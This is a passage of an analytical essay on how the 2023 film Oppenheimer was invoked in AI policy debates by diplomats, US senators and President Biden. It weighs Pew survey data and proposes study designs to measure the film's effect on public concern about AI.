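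Austrian diplomats kept using the phrase "Oppenheimer moment." Digital Watch's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Ambassador Aloisia Wörgetter compared the present to an Oppenheimer moment at a May 2025 discussion, where she argued for a binding agreement by 2026. Internet Governance Forum's *A Oppenheimer Moment* (2025) announces an hour-long round table on autonomous weapons, continuing a discussion Austria hosted at the previous year's forum. These examples show that the phrase lasted, but they all come from one government's campaign or grew out of it, so they are weak evidence of how widely it spread.

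Even Schallenberg didn't use the Oppenheimer comparison in every speech. In *Statement at the 78th Session of the UN General Assembly*, delivered two months after the film opened, Schallenberg (2023) mentioned AI once, as an example of a disruptive technology. In *Statement at the 79th Session of the UN General Assembly*, Schallenberg (2024) listed the rise of AI beside climate change and environmental disasters. He didn't name Oppenheimer in either speech. A minister covering all of world politics has little time for any one comparison, but he seems to have kept this one for a conference about weapons, where it fit best.

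Comparisons between AI and the bomb were already common by the spring of 2023, before the film came out, and Alan Cooper had used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" in 2018. The film probably made Oppenheimer a name that a general audience would recognise. Without it, Schallenberg might have spoken of Hiroshima or the Manhattan Project instead. Counting the phrase in newspapers from before and after July 2023 would help to test this, provided that the count left out reviews of the film and articles that merely repeated Nolan's remark.

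### Congress in the week of the release

Most members of Congress who mentioned the film that week were joking about *Barbie*. Roll Call's *‘Oppenheimer’ sparks nuclear debate. Will Congress join in?* (2023) quotes Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who replied "why not both?" to people who assumed he would choose *Oppenheimer*. But two senators used the attention to promote causes they already supported.

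Edward Markey publicised his meeting with Kai Bird while the Senate was finishing its annual defence bill, to which he wanted to add his ban on AI launching nuclear weapons. He said that an AI arms race was beginning, and that officials should remember how Oppenheimer "created a monster he ultimately could not contain". The film gave Markey publicity and a famous supporter for a policy he already had, since he had introduced his bill in April, before the film's release.

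Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted compensation for people in his state who had become ill from nuclear tests and uranium mining. A 1990 law paid some victims elsewhere but left out those who lived near the Trinity site. Luján called the film a chance to educate millions of Americans, though he worried that people weren't paying attention to the victims. On 27 July, six days after the film opened, the Senate voted to extend compensation to people who had lived near the site. The timing suggests the film may have helped, but supporters had been asking for this for years, and Congress then dropped the measure from the final defence bill and didn't make it law until 2025.

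At the New York panel on 15 July, Chuck Todd asked Nolan what he would want members of Congress to learn from the film. In the answer that Roll Call prints, Nolan said that people's fear of nuclear weapons rises and falls with world events although "the threat is constant", and that some of the closest calls had come in fairly calm times. He also said that evening that AI researchers spoke of their Oppenheimer moment, but his answer about Congress treated the film's lesson as mainly a nuclear one.

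The article ends with a remark by Oppenheimer that would have suited the AI debate better than most of the ones people quoted that summer. In 1953 he wrote that the growth of America's atomic programme, "though natural technically, is not inevitable", and that it would not have happened if Congress had refused to fund it. This is almost the opposite of Sam Altman's paraphrase of him, that technology happens because it is possible, and it makes lawmakers responsible as well as scientists.

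### The Senate hearing of 25 July

Four days after the film opened, a Senate subcommittee questioned Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell about regulating AI. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that nobody mentioned the film in more than two hours of discussion, although the chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, mentioned the physicist Oppenheimer twice.

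The first time, Blumenthal was responding to a story in Russell's written testimony about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal said that people had often done what others thought impossible, citing the Moon landing and the Manhattan Project under Oppenheimer, "who now has become a boldface term in popular print". He concluded that the country knew "how to do big things" and should make a similar effort to control AI. He was using Oppenheimer's story to encourage legislators, whereas Nolan offered it as a warning to inventors.

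Blumenthal returned to the subject when the witnesses discussed the open release of models. Bengio quoted Geoffrey Hinton as asking, "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal thought the comparison was apt. He said he had been reading a biography of Oppenheimer, and that nuclear bombs and atomic energy came to mind whenever he thought about AI. He closed the hearing by saying that he didn't know who the Prometheus of AI was. This suggests that the book was *American Prometheus*, although he called it the most recent biography and there have been later ones.

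Blumenthal had noticed Oppenheimer's new fame and may have been reading about him because of the film, but the film didn't change what he wanted to do about AI. He had already held two hearings on the subject, and he and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, had introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies. At the July hearing he proposed licences for high-risk development, outside testing of models and a new agency. To explain why people were afraid, he mentioned the imitation of his own voice that he had played at an earlier hearing, and constituents who kept telling him that AI was "scary".

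Social media was the more common warning, and all four senators who spoke used it to show what happens when Congress waits too long. Biden had made the same point at the White House. Hawley pointed out that some of the same companies were involved in both. He was more concerned about a few corporations holding too much power than about an inventor's conscience, and he questioned Amodei closely about Google's stake in Anthropic.

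Russell said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and somebody used it to make a bomb, a warning on the packet would not free the company from liability. He thought developers who publish AI models open to misuse should consider whether they would be liable too. This is a more precise version of Nolan's demand for accountability, and it doesn't depend on anyone having seen the film.

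### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The clearest evidence that a film affected an official's view of AI in 2023 concerns *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which opened in the United States nine days before *Oppenheimer*. Its villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. President Biden watched the film at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

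Reed watched the film with Biden and described Biden's reaction on the record. His account is better evidence than a coincidence of dates, but it is still one aide's remark, perhaps partly a joke, made while the White House was promoting an executive order on AI. The order, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

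Boak and O'Brien also describe how much else Biden had seen and heard:

- His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his Cabinet.
- He met technology executives, scientists and civil society groups. At a meeting in San Francisco in June, he told the groups to take as long as they needed.
- He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that a program could copy a person's voice from three seconds of sound.

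They connect one of these experiences, the demonstrations of fakes, to a specific policy. The danger of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling AI-generated content, and the order required the Commerce Department to issue guidance on it. They don't connect any part of the order to the Entity. The film may have made Biden more worried, but the demonstrations are more likely to have affected what he signed.

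Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed had said only that the film gave an already worried president more to worry about. In July, several outlets had similarly presented Nolan's account of what researchers said as his own prediction.

*Mission: Impossible* also had a simpler message about AI. Quartz wrote in July that it amplified the dangers of weaponised AI explicitly, and that *Oppenheimer* did so only implicitly. *Mission: Impossible* shows an out-of-control AI, the Entity, sinking a submarine. Because *Oppenheimer* contains no AI, its viewers had to make the connection themselves or get it from an interview with Nolan, a newspaper or a friend. Much of the effect attributed to the film may have come from its publicity.

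### The Pew survey

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,201 US adults from 31 July to 6 August 2023, starting ten days after the film opened. It drew them from an online panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and weighted the answers to reflect the adult population. Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 10 percent were more excited than concerned, and 36 percent felt both equally.

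Pew had asked the same question in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Comparing the two surveys shows how opinion changed among people who had heard "a lot" or "a little" about AI.

| Group and answer | December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% |
| Heard a lot about AI, more concerned | 31% | 47% |
| Heard a lot about AI, more excited | 23% | 15% |
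| Heard a little about AI, more concerned | 39% | 58% |

Alec Tyson, who helped direct the research, told TechNewsWorld that a 14-point rise in eight months was "a notable shift". *Oppenheimer* had been out for less than two of the about 35 weeks between the surveys. The rest of that time included the release of GPT-4, the letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google, the statement on extinction and the Hollywood strikes. Pew took no measurement in early July, so its figures don't show how much of the rise came before the film.

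Too few people had seen *Oppenheimer* by 30 July for the film to have directly caused the whole 14-point rise in concern about AI. It had taken roughly $174 million in the United States and Canada by then. Tickets for *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* cost about $13.20 on average there on their first weekend. At that price, *Oppenheimer* had sold about 13 million tickets, at most one for every 20 American adults. If every one of those viewers had been unconcerned about AI beforehand and concerned afterwards, the national figure would have risen by five points.

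A more realistic guess is that the film changed the answer of one viewer in ten, which would raise the national figure by half a point. Even a perfectly random sample of 11,201 people has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so Pew couldn't have detected the change. The calculation leaves out people who skipped the film but read about Nolan's warnings. There were probably many of them, but they were also reading other news about AI, so it's impossible to tell from their answers which influenced them.

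Pew's analysis doesn't compare people who had seen *Oppenheimer* with people who hadn't, and its main question was about AI in daily life. Someone could be worried about AI without having any opinion of OpenAI or believing that AI might cause human extinction. The specific uses Pew asked about also had little to do with the catastrophe imagined in the film's closing scene. Answers were most negative about privacy, where 53 percent said AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their information private. People were more positive about other uses, such as looking for products online, where 49 percent thought AI did more to help than to hurt and 15 percent thought the reverse.

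Older people were more worried than younger ones. Among adults 65 and over, 61 percent were mostly concerned and 4 percent mostly excited, compared with 42 percent and 17 percent of those under 30. In another Pew survey in June 2025, long after the film had left cinemas, half of Americans were still more concerned than excited. A lasting increase in concern is easier to explain by AI products that people kept using and reading about than by one film, though the film could have added a little in 2023.

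### How to measure the film's effect

A better study would survey the same people before the release and again some weeks later, and ask which of them had seen the film. Researchers could then subtract the change among those who hadn't seen it from the change among those who had. In an invented example, concern about AI rises from 40 to 56 percent among viewers and from 38 to 52 percent among everyone else. The film could explain about two points of the viewers' 16-point rise, because concern also rose 14 points among people who hadn't seen it. Pew's panel would have suited this method well, because its members answer many surveys.

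The method still has a weakness, because people choose what to watch. In 2004 the researcher Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about climate change, were more worried about global warming than those who hadn't. Some viewers may have seen it because they were already worried. Similarly, people who followed AI news closely may have been more eager to see *Oppenheimer* and quicker to change their minds that summer.

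The usual solution is to assign people at random. Researchers could offer free tickets to a random half of the people in a study and question both halves afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of size *d*, where *p* is the share who are concerned. If about half are concerned, detecting a difference of five points takes about 1,600 people in each group, and more if many of those offered free tickets did not use them.

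Because the film doesn't mention AI, the study should also separate the film's effect from that of Nolan's remarks about AI in publicity. One group could watch the film, another could read the remarks, a third could do both and a fourth neither. Researchers should ask about trust in particular AI companies as well as AI in general. They should also ask about nuclear weapons, because if the film didn't change people's views of its main subject, it would be surprising if it changed their views of companies such as OpenAI.

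### How people argue about AI

Research on how people discuss AI can't measure the film's effect, but it helps explain why such different speakers could use the same story. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed people who worked with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They were looking for "frames", the mental patterns people use to interpret a subject and decide what to do about it.

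The researchers found that people mainly disagree about how developers make AI, whether an AI system is more like a tool or a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. They also found that people struggle to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society. Nolan's argument was largely about responsibility, and he answered that question by treating AI as a tool. Karp and the pause letter's signatories were arguing about speed. Oppenheimer's life is relevant to all of these questions, since he rushed to build the atomic bomb, advised against the hydrogen bomb and spent years thinking about his responsibility.

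Anthis and colleagues warn that it is hard to promote a nuanced position when people fall back on familiar frames. This may partly explain why so many headline writers turned Nolan's remarks about responsibility into a warning about dangerous machines. The fear was much older than the film. A study they review, by Fast and Horvitz, covered 30 years of *New York Times* articles about AI and had already found growing concern about losing control of it.

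In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American interview show, into chains of premises. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes, and values, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. On existential risk, 82 percent of the pairs that matched an optimist's argument with a pessimist's had incompatible conclusions. The figure was 37 percent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 percent for its effect on human relationships.

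The optimists and pessimists on existential risk mostly disagreed about what AI will be able to do and what would cause a disaster. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. People debating relationships disagreed more about values and definitions, such as whether a friendship with a chatbot counts as real.

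If that is right, *Oppenheimer* was unlikely to settle the experts' argument about extinction. The film is strongest on guilt, loyalty and responsibility, and it offers no evidence about how fast AI will improve. LeCun could admire the film and still think that engineers would notice a dangerous AI in time. But podcast guests are unusual in having settled opinions. Someone who had never thought about the question might leave the cinema feeling that a man-made catastrophe was more likely, whether or not the film had given them a reason to think so.

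The review of the nuclear analogy by Hatz helps to explain why the comparison survives so many objections. Writers often use it for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike:

- **Borrowing ideas.** One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction, in which each side avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return. In the AI version, rival countries would each be able to sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects, which might deter both from trying to dominate.
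- **Learning from failures.** Writers use the failed Baruch Plan to show what to avoid.
- **Making bold plans seem possible.** Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of the most dangerous nuclear activities. Writers cite this when they propose something equally ambitious for AI.

Several of the officials used Oppenheimer in the last of these ways. Blumenthal wanted senators to believe that government could still do something difficult, and Schallenberg wanted states to negotiate a treaty. Software is easier to copy than uranium, which matters for writing the treaty but doesn't refute either of them. Neither argument is evidence that AI is as dangerous as the bomb.

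Markey's talk of an AI arms race depends more on similarity. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a particular weapon, but they accept that countries could have an arms race in military AI. Markey was trying to keep AI away from nuclear launches, so his use of the term is easier to defend than a headline that applies it to companies competing to sell chatbots.
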